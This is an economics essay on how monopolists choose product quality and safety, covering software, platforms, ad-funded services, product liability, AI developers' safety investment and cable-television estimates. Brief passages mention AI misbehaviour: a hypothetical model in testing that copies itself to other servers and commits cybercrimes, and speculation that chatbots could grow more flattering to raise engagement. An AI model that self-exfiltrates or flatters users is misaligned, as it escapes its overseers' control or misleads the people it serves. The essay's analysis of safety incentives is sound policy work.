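A ban can still be worthwhile. In the example with g(q) = √q, it lowers the top quality only from 0.65 to 0.63, and everybody now gets that version. The price of the full product falls from 0.86 to 0.79, total surplus rises from 0.88 to 0.91 (the maximum is 1), and nearly every buyer is better off. But Dall'Ara and Sartori note that a company under a ban may choose to exclude the least keen buyers, who then lose the cheap version they had. In the example, this would happen if development cost less than half as much.

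### Rivals and free basic versions

Competition has a similar mixed effect in their model. Several identical firms each choose a quality and pay for it, then see what the others have built and set their prices. Any quality that two firms can supply ends up free, because they undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of a copy, which is zero. Only the firm with the best product earns anything, and only on the features that no rival can match.

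This makes development a contest in which losers still pay. A firm that knew its rivals' qualities in advance would build either the monopolist's quality or nothing, so the only predictable outcome is that one firm enters and acts as a monopolist. If two or more firms are active, each must choose its quality at random to keep the others from planning around it. The best product is then always worse than the monopolist's, but more people may get the undamaged version, and the second-best product is free.

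For the program worth θq, in Dall’Ara and Sartori's solution with two active firms, each firm draws its quality uniformly at random between 0 and 1/4. The better product has an average quality of 1/6, down from 1/4 under monopoly. The worse one averages 1/12 and is free, so people who had no program under monopoly now have a basic one. Buyers' surplus rises from 0.031 to 0.052, but total surplus falls from 0.063 to 0.052, because two firms pay for development and neither makes a profit on average.

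Total surplus can be higher or lower under duopoly than under monopoly. It is lower if the monopolist would have given everyone the full version, since competition then only lowers quality and duplicates costs. It is higher if the development cost is nearly the same whatever the quality. Having three or four active firms always yields less total surplus than having two. These conclusions depend on firms committing to a quality before they compete on price, and on products being so alike that buyers care only about quality and price. A firm with a loyal following or a distinctive product could charge for its basic version.

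### Features that hesitant buyers want most

Quality can never be too high in Dall'Ara and Sartori's model because one number, θ, determines both how much a person wants the product and how much they want it improved, so keener buyers always value an extra unit of quality more. Without this assumption, people above the cutoff might value an improvement less than the person at the cutoff, and the proof would fail. The model also measures quality on a single scale, which leaves out features that beginners want and experts do not.

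Varian (1990), in *Economic Incentives in Software Design*, relaxes this for software that a monopolist sells in a single version, with most costs paid up front. He separates the trouble of learning a program, which a user goes through once, from the trouble of operating it, which comes with every use. A person who uses the program n times would pay up to

(b − v)n − F,

where b is the benefit of each use, v is the cost in time and effort of each use, and F is the cost of learning.

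An improvement that saves ten cents' worth of time each time a program is used is worth $30 a year to someone who opens the program 300 times and $5 to someone who opens it 50 times. The marginal buyer is the light user, so the company can charge only $5 more for the improvement and invests too little in making the program quick to use. A better manual that saves every buyer $5 of effort is like the heating in the concert hall. The company can charge every buyer the full $5, and it invests the right amount for that number of buyers.

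Varian then supposes that everyone uses the program once a year, as with tax software, but some find it harder to learn than others. The marginal buyer is now the slowest learner, who values an easier program more than the average buyer does. The company therefore spends too much on making the program easy, and society would gain if the program were slightly harder to learn. In the earlier market, ease of learning was at the right level, even though the feature and the way the company paid for it were the same.

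He holds the number of buyers fixed in this comparison. Counting the people who are priced out can reverse the result when the cost of quality is paid once. Suppose a person of type θ would pay 10θ for a program and a further (1 − θ)q for a built-in tutorial of quality q, which costs q²/2 to develop. The monopolist sells to about 51% of people and chooses a tutorial of quality 0.26, which is twice the best level for its buyers, 0.13. But if everyone had the program, as they ought to, the best quality would be 0.5, because the people who are priced out need the tutorial most.

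So quality can be too high by the same-quantity benchmark even when its cost is paid only once. It is also too high by the full-optimum benchmark only if the marginal buyer's valuation exceeds the average by enough to outweigh everything the excluded buyers would gain. The talk at the concert hall met this condition because the hall excluded nobody.

Varian suggests that the distortion in his first model would disappear if the company could charge for each use. His heavy and light users get the same benefit from each use of the program, so a charge per use could collect more from heavy users in proportion to what they gain. A uniform charge works less well when some uses are worth far more than others, because the value of the least valuable use then determines the price, as it did for Sheshinski's consumers.

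### When other users are part of the quality

The quality of some products depends on who else uses them. A credit card is more useful when more shops accept it, and a newspaper may be less pleasant to read when it carries more advertisements. *A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms* (Weyl 2009, a draft of an article published in 2010) applies Spence's argument to companies that offer such products, serving two or more groups and charging each its own price.

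Suppose a card company has 1,000 cardholders. One more shop that accepts the card is worth $3 a year to the average cardholder, but only $1 to the marginal one. The shop brings cardholders $3,000 of benefit, but the company can raise their fees by only $1 each without losing anybody, so it gains $1,000. It will offer shops less to join than it should. In general, Weyl writes the price the company charges one group as the sum of three parts:

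- the socially optimal price, which is the cost of serving the new member minus the benefit that member brings to the other group;
- the usual monopoly markup;
- the Spence distortion, which is the number of people in the other group multiplied by the difference between their average valuation of a new member and the marginal one's.

In the example the last part is 1,000 × ($3 − $1), or $2,000 per shop.

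The distortion can again go in either direction. Weyl imagines that American Express's most loyal cardholders most want shops to accept the card, so the company recruits too few shops. A newspaper's most loyal readers may be wealthy people who would pay a lot to avoid advertisements, while hesitant readers mind them less. The newspaper then runs too many advertisements, unless its monopoly over advertisers leads it to charge them so much that the two distortions cancel. These examples illustrate the theory, and Weyl has no data showing that either company's customers are like this. He also thinks the distortion may matter more for platforms than for ordinary products. Once a platform has recruited a shop for some cardholders, it can give the rest access to that shop at no extra cost, so selling a version with fewer shops would be wasteful.

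Tan and Wright (2018), in a comment on *A Price Theory of Multi-sided Platforms*, argue that the three-part formula misstates the comparison between the monopolist's price and the socially optimal one. Properly interpreted, the formula describes the monopolist's marginal incentives when it sets prices, and the total distortion in prices can be very different. Weyl (2018), in a reply also titled *A Price Theory of Multi-sided Platforms*, accepts the clarification, regrets his confusing labels and says he had always meant the equations this way.

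The $3 and the $1 are valuations among the 1,000 people who hold the card now. A planner would choose different numbers of cardholders and shops, which would change both the average and the marginal cardholder, so the socially optimal price is not simply today's price minus the markup and the $2,000. The same-quantity benchmark differs from the full optimum for the same reason. In the extreme case of the headphone maker, the average buyer valued quality more than the marginal buyer did, yet quality matched the full optimum.

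Tan's later paper, *Pricing distortions in multi-sided platforms*, identifies two further distortions that arise when each group cares about the size of the other. One can exactly offset the Spence distortion, and in one example a monopolist charges both groups less than a planner would. The gap between average and marginal valuations therefore shows the direction in which a company's incentives are distorted at its current position, but not whether its prices are above or below the planner's, or by how much.

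### The marginal user of a free product

Many online services are free and earn money by selling their users' attention to advertisers. Such a service still has a marginal user, the person for whom it is only just worth the time it takes and the advertisements that come with it.

Advertising changes a company's choice of quality even if the company can still charge users. *Mechanism Design and Innovation Incentive for an Ad-Funded Platform* (Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim, 2024) begins with an example that includes the program worth θq as a special case. Suppose each user also brings the company r in advertising revenue and the advertisements bother no one. The table shows what the company would do.

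| Advertising revenue per user | Quality | Share who use it | Price | Users' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 60% | 0.095 | 0.044 |
| 0.07 | 0.23 | 65% | 0.078 | 0.048 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Each extra user is now worth more to the company, so it lowers the price to attract people who care less about quality. The marginal-buyer rule still applies, but advertising has replaced the marginal buyer with someone less interested. With advertising revenue of 0.05, for instance, the marginal user has θ = 0.395 instead of 0.5, and multiplying that by the share of users gives the new quality of 0.24. Users as a group gain at first, because fewer of them are excluded. Once advertising revenue passes about 0.074, the company does better by showing advertisements to everybody. Its marginal user then has θ = 0 and places no value on quality, so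 it spends nothing on it. (The example lets people go on viewing something worthless because viewing costs them nothing.)

If using the service takes some effort, a little advertising can raise quality. Ichihashi and colleagues find that quality rises with advertising revenue until that revenue equals the cost of a user's attention, then falls. Up to that point, advertising leads the company to serve people it had excluded, and they increase what it can earn from better quality. Beyond that point, the added users reduce what it can charge everyone else.

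*Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim, 2025), the newer version of the paper, covers services that combine free and paid tiers. A newspaper might let everyone read some articles and charge for the rest, while a video service might show everyone the same videos and charge to remove the advertisements. In this model, advertisements on the free tier bring in revenue and make that tier less attractive, which lets the company charge more for the paid one. When advertising becomes more profitable in general, the company opens more content to people who pay little or nothing. Better content would then tempt paying users to move to a lower tier, so the company invests less in quality.

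Things change again if the price is stuck at zero, perhaps because the company cannot pay people to use its service without attracting fakes. A company that charges a price at least collects the marginal buyer's valuation from all of its committed buyers. A company that charges nothing collects nothing from them when it makes an improvement. It gains only from the new users the improvement attracts, or the departing users it keeps. If N(q) is the number of users and each brings in r, it stops improving the service where

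r · N′(q) = c′(q).

Suppose a free service has 1,000 users and earns $5 a year from each. One change would be worth $2 a year to every current user but would attract only ten new ones. Another would make the service worth $1 a year less to each current user, though none would leave, and would attract 50 new users who are barely interested. Each change costs the company $100 a year. The company rejects the first because it would bring in only $50, although it would be worth $2,000 to users. It makes the second because it brings in $250, although it leaves users about $1,000 worse off.

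While the price stays at zero, quality is too low if current users as a group would like more, and too high if they would like less. It no longer matters whether the marginal user values the improvement more than the average user does. The marginal user's valuation matters only because it affects how many people join or leave, and if few people are nearly indifferent between using the product and not, the company has little reason to improve quality. This way of judging quality assumes that the advertising revenue is a real gain to society, which is doubtful if the advertisements mislead people.

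Choi and Jeon (2022), in *Platform Design Biases in Ad-Funded Two-Sided Markets*, reach a related conclusion about choices that help users and hurt advertisers, or the reverse, such as how much personal data to collect. If a monopolist can set any price, its design favours users more than a planner's would, because it can charge users for what they gain but keeps only part of what advertisers gain. If its price is fixed at zero, its design favours advertisers. Strong competition can reverse that bias towards advertisers, because a service that annoys its users loses them to a rival. Choi and Jeon think Facebook's history fits this pattern. It promised strict privacy while competing with MySpace and, by the account they cite, weakened its protections once its serious competitors had gone.

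Every user in Choi and Jeon's model values an improvement equally, so the bias comes from the fixed price, not from Spence's gap between average and marginal valuations. The same assumption explains why they disagree with Ichihashi and colleagues about services that both charge users and sell advertising. Choi and Jeon find that such services favour users, while Ichihashi and colleagues, who let tastes for quality differ, find that more profitable advertising can reduce investment in quality even when the service charges a price. Allain, Bourreau and Darlas (2025), in *Digital Business Models and Quality Investment*, find that when two platforms compete, either the user-funded or the advertising-funded model can lead to more investment, depending on the market.

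Advertisers also value some users more than others. Veiga and Weyl (2011), in *Multidimensional Heterogeneity and Platform Design*, recall that American radio stations introduced soap operas to attract women, who were worth more to advertisers because they controlled household spending. In their model, a change to the product attracts some marginal users and repels others, and the company compares what the two groups are worth to it. One marginal user with money to spend can therefore influence the design more than several marginal users without it.

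If revenue depends on time spent, the margin includes how long each person uses the service as well as whether they use it at all. The company then gains from keeping someone for another ten minutes, even if that person was never going to leave for good. In the blog note *eternalizing septembers*, apoorvalal models a subscription service that starts to sell advertising. The company redesigns the service for people who will spend many hours on it, at the expense of the enthusiasts who joined first. apoorvalal speculates that consumer chatbots could become wordier and more flattering for this reason. The result depends on the assumption that the enthusiasts use the service less than other people do. If they were the heaviest users, advertising revenue would give the company a reason to design for them.

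## Models of product safety and of AI safety investment

Safety is one kind of quality, and how much buyers value it depends partly on how likely they are to get hurt. Hua and Spier (2019), in *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability*, apply Spence's argument to a monopolist whose buyers differ in how often they have accidents. The monopolist chooses how safe to make the product and can promise to compensate buyers who are hurt. Both choices depend on whether the marginal buyer has more or fewer accidents than the other buyers.

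### Accidents and compensation

Suppose only one company makes table saws, and it has two customers. An accident costs the victim $1,000. Lena saws on some weekends and has a 2% chance of an accident over the life of the saw, while Tomas saws every day and has a 10% chance. A blade guard would halve both risks, so it is worth $10 to Lena and $50 to Tomas. A saw costs $100 to make, and a guard adds $20. Society would gain from putting guards on both saws, since they would cost $40 and prevent $60 of expected harm.

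Leaving accidents aside, a saw is also worth more to Tomas ($400) than to Lena ($300). Once they allow for accidents, he would pay $300 for a saw without a guard and she would pay $280, so Lena is the marginal buyer. A guard would let the company raise the price by only $10, so it leaves the guard off.

The company could promise $1,000 to anyone who has an accident. Lena would then pay $300 for the saw, so the company would collect $20 more from each customer, or $40 in total. But it would expect to pay out $120, most of it to Tomas, who was already willing to pay more than the price. The company therefore refuses liability (legal responsibility for the harm).

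Now suppose that the saw is worth $350 to each of them, and that Tomas has more accidents because he is a clumsy beginner. This makes him the marginal buyer. Suppose also that a guard costs $40, so two guards cost $80 and prevent only $60 of harm. Without compensation, the company would fit the guards, because Tomas would pay $50 more for a saw with one. But it earns more by leaving them off and promising compensation. Both customers then pay $350, and because the company bears the whole cost of accidents, it has no reason to fit guards that cost more than they save.

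| | Tomas a heavy user: profit | Total surplus | Tomas a beginner: profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard, no compensation | $360 | $380 | $300 | $380 |
| Guard, no compensation | $340 | $400 | $320 | $360 |
| No guard, compensation | $280 | $380 | $380 | $380 |
| Guard, compensation | $300 | $400 | $360 | $360 |

Compensation works like a discount for people who have many accidents. The company gains by offering that discount to hesitant buyers and loses by offering it to those who would buy anyway.

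In Hua and Spier's general model, a buyer of type x gets a benefit of b₀ + bx from the product and has an accident with probability πx, which costs h. The number π measures how dangerous the product is, and the cost of making one unit, c(π), is higher for safer products. If everyone buys, the best level of danger for society satisfies

−c′(π) = h·E[x],

so the cost of making each unit slightly safer equals the harm this prevents for the average buyer. A company that pays no compensation replaces E[x] with the marginal buyer's x, as in Spence's result.

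A buyer's benefit after expected harm is b₀ + (b − πh)x. If b is greater than πh at the socially best π, the people who have the most accidents also gain the most from the product. Hua and Spier prove that the company then refuses liability and makes the product too dangerous. If b is less than πh, the company offers full or partial compensation and chooses the right level of safety. Private contracts can therefore correct excessive safety but not insufficient safety. In one version of their numerical example, the socially best π is 0.5 and a company that refuses liability chooses about 0.58, causing 15% more accidents.

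The harmful case is probably the more common one when buyers differ mainly in how much they use the product. Then b is the benefit of each use and πh is its expected harm. People who know the risk will not keep using a product whose expected harm per use exceeds its benefit, so b should exceed πh. Hua and Spier mention intensive users of Facebook or Amazon, who benefit more from these services but are also more exposed to data leaks. AI models may follow the same pattern. A law firm that relies on a model all day benefits more from it than someone who asks it for recipes, but also encounters more of its errors. If AI models do follow this pattern, the theory predicts that a dominant developer would refuse liability to its users and provide less safety than they would want as a group. The prediction fails if the people most at risk are novices who cannot recognise a wrong answer and benefit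 little from the model.

A law that requires full compensation would solve the problem in the first saw example. The company would earn $300 with guards and $280 without them, so it would fit the guards. Hua and Spier find that such a law produces the right level of safety whenever everyone buys the product. If the monopolist excludes some people, the law also reduces sales, and the best compulsory payment is then less than the full harm. In one simulation with a harm of 0.5, the best payment is about 0.1, and it falls to zero when safety costs a quarter more.

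Even if the company can offer a whole range of versions instead of just one, it still refuses liability when heavy users are the committed buyers, and everyone except the most accident-prone buyer gets a product that is too dangerous.

The result also holds when buyers cannot see how safe the product is, as is mostly the case with AI models. Extra safety then does not raise the price, so the company invests only to reduce the compensation it has promised. Hua and Spier show that it promises to cover less than the full harm whenever b is positive, so safety is again too low.

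Competition may not help either. In *Should Consumers be Permitted to Waive Products Liability?*, Choi and Spier (2014) find that competing firms also cut the compensation they promise, because a lower price with less compensation attracts customers who rarely have accidents. All buyers in their model value extra safety equally, so the problem comes from competition for low-risk customers, not from the Spence distortion.

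### A model provider and its business customers

Many people use an AI model through another company's product. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbots run on one provider's language model. A chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would cost the agency some of its reputation or a fine. The provider itself pays nothing for such accidents in the main model. Events unfold in four stages:

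1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. The provider and each firm bargain over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much to add to the model's safety for its own product.
4. The firms compete by choosing how much to produce.

Investment here means collecting data for safety training. More data makes accidents rarer, but with diminishing returns, in line with neural scaling laws (measured relationships between a model's error rate and the resources used to train it). If the provider uses n units of data and a firm adds k, the firm's effective amount is k + n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suits each firm less well than the firm's own data. The provider's data, however, helps every firm at once.

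Each firm has a target for this effective amount and uses its own data to make up any shortfall left by the provider. Suppose there are ten firms, the target is 8, a unit of data costs everyone the same, and ρ is 1/2. If the provider uses 25 units, each firm needs 5 fewer of its own, which saves 50 units across the industry. This is the best amount for the provider to use, because one more unit would save the firms less than one unit in total. But if the provider charges a flat subscription and has the same bargaining power as the firms, its fees capture only half of what it saves them, so it stops at 6.25 units. Each firm then saves only 2.5 units, and the industry uses 61.25 units of data instead of 55.

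The accident rate is the same in both cases, because every firm still reaches its target of 8. The provider's underinvestment wastes money here without making the products more dangerous. It can make them more dangerous only when the provider invests enough that the firms add nothing.

Competition makes the firms invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. If there are enough firms with similar products, they even invest more than would maximise the sum of profits and consumer benefits, not counting the harm that accidents do to consumers. When Tsoy includes that harm, the best level of investment can rise or fall. Investment makes models safer, but it also lowers costs and increases sales, and higher sales lead to more of the accidents that training cannot prevent.

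A minimum standard for the firms' products has no effect if it is below their target, and raises investment if it is above. In the example, a minimum of 25 units for the provider's model would save the industry money but leave the accident rate unchanged, because each firm would cut its own contribution from 5.5 units to 3. Reducing accidents would require a minimum above 64 units, where the provider's contribution alone would exceed the firms' target. Tsoy finds that, with perfect enforcement, neither kind of minimum lowers overall safety, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market or lead firms to stop using the model. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fees, which rise to cover it.

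The Spence distortion plays no part in these results. In Tsoy's model, consumers do not pay for safety, and safety lowers the firms' costs by the same amount on every unit they sell, so there is no gap between a marginal and an average valuation. Tsoy's consumers are also identical, each representing the average of all consumers, but that alone would not rule out the distortion, because Sheshinski's identical consumers still valued quality differently on their first and last units. The provider underinvests because the firms keep part of the gain when they bargain over fees. It still underinvests in Tsoy's extension with competitors, which lower its fees but not its investment, as long as switching is difficult. The model leaves out catastrophic risks and covers only the smaller errors that scaling laws can describe.

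### Rules that backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a similar chain with one developer and one specialist that adapts the developer's model to a particular use. The two first agree on how to divide the revenue, which is higher for safer products. The developer then brings the model to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise it further.

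Suppose the companies split the revenue equally, each unit of final safety brings in revenue of 1, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table shows the outcomes, calculated from the paper's formulas, under three sets of rules.

| Minimum safety | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
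| 0.4 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The minimum of 0.4 reduces safety, even though it is lower than the level the two companies would have reached without a rule. Once the law requires the specialist to reach 0.4, the developer can contribute nothing, and the specialist still makes a small profit and so stays in business. Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs rise with the square of the investment, then for any division of revenue that gives both companies a share, some weak rule on the specialist alone will reduce safety in this way.

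Safety rules that bind both the developer and the specialist can make both companies richer. Each company pays the full cost of the safety it adds but receives only half of the revenue, so both add too little. Both would gain if they each added more, but the specialist would be tempted to break a promise to do so after the developer had done its part. A binding rule removes that temptation, which may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

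Tsoy finds no such backfiring, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and to the fact that they don't model bargaining and competition directly. When the companies agree on payment probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they divide the revenue before either invests, so the developer keeps its share even if it does nothing. In Tsoy's, the provider negotiates its fee after investing and would get less for a worse AI model. Real contracts could take either form, so a regulator would need to know which is more common before relying on a rule that applies only to specialists.

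In Laufer and colleagues' model, revenue simply rises with safety, and individual buyers do not appear. Searches found no model of AI safety investment that separates the marginal user from the average user. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) simulates a market for language models in which some users care much more about safety than others, and users also differ in price sensitivity and brand loyalty. These traits would help determine which users were close to leaving, but the link from those users' taste for safety to a developer's spending still has to come from Hua and Spier's saw example and Spence's general argument.

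Research on social media comes closer. In *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (2021), a platform funded by advertising decides how many extreme posts to remove. Removal drives away some extreme users but makes reading more pleasant for others. The platform considers how much removal adds for the marginal user. In *The economics of content moderation*, Jiménez-Durán also treats moderation as a choice of quality, and tests its effects by randomly reporting hateful posts on Twitter. People attacked in the posts became more active after the reports, which benefits a platform that sells advertising. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of Twitter moderation* (2022), moderation can serve both profit and welfare if its effects outside the platform are small. For AI, those outside effects may be the largest part of the problem.

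### Harm to people who are not customers

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes accidents by who is hurt and how badly. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the distinction does not depend on the argument for insurance.

| | Harm to customers | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows a model's faulty advice | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted work |
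| Large and rare | A coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down a customer's core systems | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes |

Customers who expect a product to harm them will pay less for it or stop buying it, so the seller has some reason to prevent the harm. Trout concludes from a review of economic theory that liability matters less for harm to customers than for harm to others, because the market already deters some of it. Third parties can't respond to harm by buying less of a product they don't buy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give the example of intimate images made of a person without consent, where the person in the image is harmed but the developer's customer is the person who made the image.

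To see how this changes the Spence distortion, suppose three monopolists have the same costs and buyers as the three versions of the concert hall, but the improvement is a safety feature. As before, the average valuation is 0.25 in each market, and each monopolist chooses a level of safety equal to its marginal buyer's valuation. If each unit of safety also saves outsiders an amount e, the best level of safety rises from 0.25 to 0.25 + e, but the monopolists' choices stay the same because nobody pays them for the benefit to outsiders. The last three columns show how much total surplus each market loses compared with the best level of safety.

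| Marginal buyer's valuation | Safety chosen | Loss if e = 0 (best level 0.25) | Loss if e = 0.25 (best level 0.5) | Loss if e = 2 (best level 2.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 2.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.03 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0 | 1.53 |

When e is 0.25, the monopolist that gave its buyers more safety than they wanted provides exactly the best level. The one whose safety level had been right for its buyers provides half the best level. When e is 2, even the monopolist that provides the most safety of the three provides less than a quarter of the best level.

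More generally, a monopolist provides too much safety for its number of buyers only if the marginal buyer values safety more than the average buyer does, and this difference, multiplied by the number of buyers, exceeds the benefit to outsiders. If a developer has 100 million paying users, and its marginal user values a safety improvement at $5 a year more than the average user does, the improvement earns the developer $500 million a year more than it is worth to the users. But if the improvement also lowers the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in 10,000, it is worth a further $1 billion a year to outsiders, and the developer will still invest too little.

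Who the marginal user is can determine whether a developer invests too little or too much in preventing everyday errors that mostly hurt users. It makes little difference for catastrophic risks, where a developer would underinvest even if its marginal users cared more about safety than anyone else did.

It would not help much either that the users are potential victims themselves. Someone who fears that a developer's next model could cause a pandemic is in no less danger after cancelling a subscription. As with Sibly's water pressure, the protection reaches people whether or not they buy, so it adds nothing to what they will pay for the product. In the example, e therefore has to include what the buyers themselves gain from a lower risk of catastrophe. A user might still cancel in protest, but this would not make the user any safer unless many others joined in.

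### What liability can and cannot do

If the three monopolists had to compensate outsiders in full, they would take e into account. With e at 2, each of them would choose an amount of safety within 0.25 of the best level, 2.25, if it stayed in business, so the marginal buyer's taste would cause only a small error. But they would probably close. If each unit of safety prevents 2 units of harm all the way up to the best level, the harm without any safety must be at least 4.5, which is three times what the product is worth to its buyers. Preventing that harm costs more than the product is worth, so society would be better off without the product. (This assumes that the product itself causes all the harm. It would not follow if e included the benefit to the public when other developers adopt the same safety methods.)

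Liability is harder to apply when a customer uses the product to hurt someone. Hay and Spier argue that the customer should pay first and that the manufacturer should cover only what the customer cannot afford. This gives the manufacturer a reason to make misuse harder. However, it distorts how much the manufacturer sells if people's willingness to pay is related to how likely they are to do harm, and it distorts safety if customers differ in wealth. Bengio and colleagues add that AI harms can be difficult to trace to a particular design choice, and that responsibility may lie with the developer, the firm that built the application or the user.

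For catastrophes, the main limit is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer with assets of $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can expect to lose only $1 billion, so it would refuse to spend $2 billion on removing the risk. Trout's remedy is insurance, which the law would have to require because a company has little reason to insure against damages it could never pay. An insurer that could cover the whole loss would charge the developer in advance for the risk, and would charge less if the developer reduced it. Trout expects this to require a specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own jointly, since ordinary policies usually exclude such risks.

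In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one anonymous participant points out that developers could earn trillions of dollars from AI powerful enough to automate the economy, but would never be held liable if it led to human extinction. No insurer could cover extinction either, so any incentive to prevent it has to reach the developer beforehand, through regulation or through the conscience and fear of the people who work there.

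## Estimates from cable television

The models so far show which way a monopolist will distort quality, given its buyers' tastes. To find out what happens in a real market, economists have to measure those tastes, including the tastes of committed buyers, which sales records do not contain. They have tried to do this for American cable television using a method called structural estimation. They assume a general form for viewers' tastes and companies' costs, then look for the specific tastes and costs that best explain the prices, packages and subscriber numbers in many towns. From these they calculate what a planner would have offered the same viewers. Nobody can observe the planner's choice, so the answer depends on the assumed forms as well as on the data.

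Cable suits this approach. Until satellite television arrived in 1994, most towns had only one cable company, and the main alternative was an aerial. Each local system set its own prices and channel line-up, so economists can compare thousands of near-monopolists. A larger package included every channel in the smaller ones, so a single number can represent quality. Crawford and colleagues add up the channels in a package, weighting each one by the average fee that cable systems paid to carry it, so ESPN counts for more than a home shopping channel. Systems paid these fees for every subscriber, so better quality raised the cost of each sale, as it did for the headphone maker.

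### Small packages in 1995

Crawford and Shum (2007), in *Monopoly Quality Degradation and Regulation in Cable Television*, studied 1,042 cable systems in 1995, when satellite companies had just 3.4% of the market. Of these, 730 sold one package, 240 sold two and 72 sold three. Where a system sold two packages, subscribers paid an average of $1.72 per channel for the smaller and $1.10 for the larger. This difference alone does not prove a distortion, because connecting and billing a household costs about the same whichever package it buys.

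To measure quality, Crawford and Shum use Mussa and Rosen's theory of tiers. A household with taste t would pay up to tq for a package of quality q, which costs the company q²/2 to supply, so the best quality for that household is t. In Beloit, Kansas, 7% of households bought a small package for $10.03 and 75% bought a large one for $21.39. If these were the company's most profitable choices, the theory requires four things:

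- The large package has the right quality for its least keen buyer, so q₂ = t₂.
- The price of the small package is the most that its least keen buyer would pay, so t₁q₁ = 10.03.
- The least keen buyer of the large package is indifferent between the two, so t₂q₂ − 21.39 = t₂q₁ − 10.03.
- The small package is worse than its least keen buyer would want, by an amount that depends on how many people buy each package: q₁ = t₁ − (75/7)(t₂ − t₁).

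The last condition compares what the firm would earn by improving the small package for the 7% who buy it with the discount it would have to give the other 75% to keep them from trading down. Together, the four equations give tastes for quality of about 4.5 and 4.7 and a small package of quality 2.25, which is half the efficient quality for the buyer of that package who values quality least.

In systems with two packages, the smaller one fell short by an average of 45%. In systems with three, the smallest fell short by 30% and the middle one by 11%. The theory assumes that smaller packages fall short, so the data could be used only to estimate by how much.

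These figures are lower bounds because they compare each package with what is best for its least keen buyer, and its other buyers would want higher quality. The same measure assumes that the shortfall is zero for every system's best package, and for all 730 systems that sold only one, so it leaves out the Spence distortion. In a rough calculation that assumes tastes are spread evenly among each package's buyers, Crawford and Shum find that single packages were 10% to 38% worse than the average subscriber would have wanted. In their model, that gap is the shortfall from the same-quantity benchmark.

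Crawford and Shum warn that their estimates are sensitive to the assumed cost curve, and their appendix reports shortfalls of 53% to 79% when costs rise more steeply. But those larger figures compare q with t, which is the best quality only when the cost is q²/2. If the marginal cost of quality is qʳ, the best quality is t^(1/r). With that correction, the averages in the appendix give shortfalls of about 11%, 30% and 44–45% under each of the cost curves they try. The estimates therefore seem less sensitive to the assumed cost curve than Crawford and Shum suggest.

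The method infers quality from prices and market shares and does not use data on the channels in each package, so those data can be used to check the estimates. Packages that included ESPN had higher inferred quality, and the difference was worth $4.22 a month to the least keen buyer of a system's best package. Most other popular channels also raised inferred quality, although TNT appeared to lower it slightly.

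Crawford and Shum also compared cable systems with and without local price regulation. About 12% of the systems were in places where the local authority had registered to regulate basic cable prices under a 1992 law. After controlling for income, age, household size and system capacity, the smaller packages in those places were about 24% better and cost $3.55 more, while the best packages were only 3% better and cost $1.18 more. Quality per dollar was 17% higher for the smaller packages and 2% lower for the best ones. Crawford and Shum think the law worked less as a price cap than as a minimum standard, since it required systems to offer a tier with all the local broadcast stations.

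However, authorities chose whether to register, so the places that did may have differed in other ways. Crawford and Shum try to correct for this by using the share of people living in rural areas, where regulation is harder to organise. The estimated effects become larger, but too imprecise to rule out no effect. The correction is also doubtful because rural viewers may want cable more or less than others. Even if regulation raised quality, it may not have increased total surplus, because higher prices can drive buyers away, as in the concert hall example.

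### Large packages after satellite

Crawford and colleagues use 12,214 observations from 1997 to 2006, each covering one cable system in one year. Their model allows quality to be too high as well as too low. Viewers in the model choose cable, satellite or neither, and differ in how much they mind a higher price and how much they like extra quality.

Crawford and colleagues use the estimated tastes to predict how many subscribers a company would gain or lose by changing its price or package. They then infer its costs by assuming that it had already chosen the most profitable price and package. Suppose a company charges $20 and would lose 4% of its subscribers if it raised the price by 1%. This price is the most profitable only if a quarter of it is margin, so each subscriber must cost the company $15. If one more unit of quality would attract 10% more subscribers at the same price, that unit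 must add 50 cents to the cost of serving each subscriber, because the company would already have improved the package if it added less.

Cable companies may charge more in towns where viewers like them for reasons missing from the data, such as good service, and this could make viewers look less sensitive to price than they are. Crawford and colleagues deal with this by using the prices and packages of other cable systems with the same owner. An owner negotiates channel fees for all its systems together, so their prices and packages reflect shared costs. The method works if the other systems' prices and packages are unrelated to what viewers in a given town like about their local company.

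The planner in this study sets both quality and price, so the comparison is with the full optimum. The table shows average levels, with monthly prices in 1997 dollars.

| Package | Actual quality | Planner's quality | Actual price | Planner's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only package | 3.26 | 3.44 | $22.34 | $17.14 |
| Smaller of two | 3.07 | 1.57 | $18.08 | $10.91 |
| Larger of two | 5.25 | 3.54 | $33.30 | $14.40 |
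| Smallest of three | 2.55 | 0.90 | $18.19 | $10.08 |
| Middle of three | 7.36 | 2.74 | $33.85 | $12.99 |
| Largest of three | 9.13 | 3.88 | $61.00 | $15.29 |

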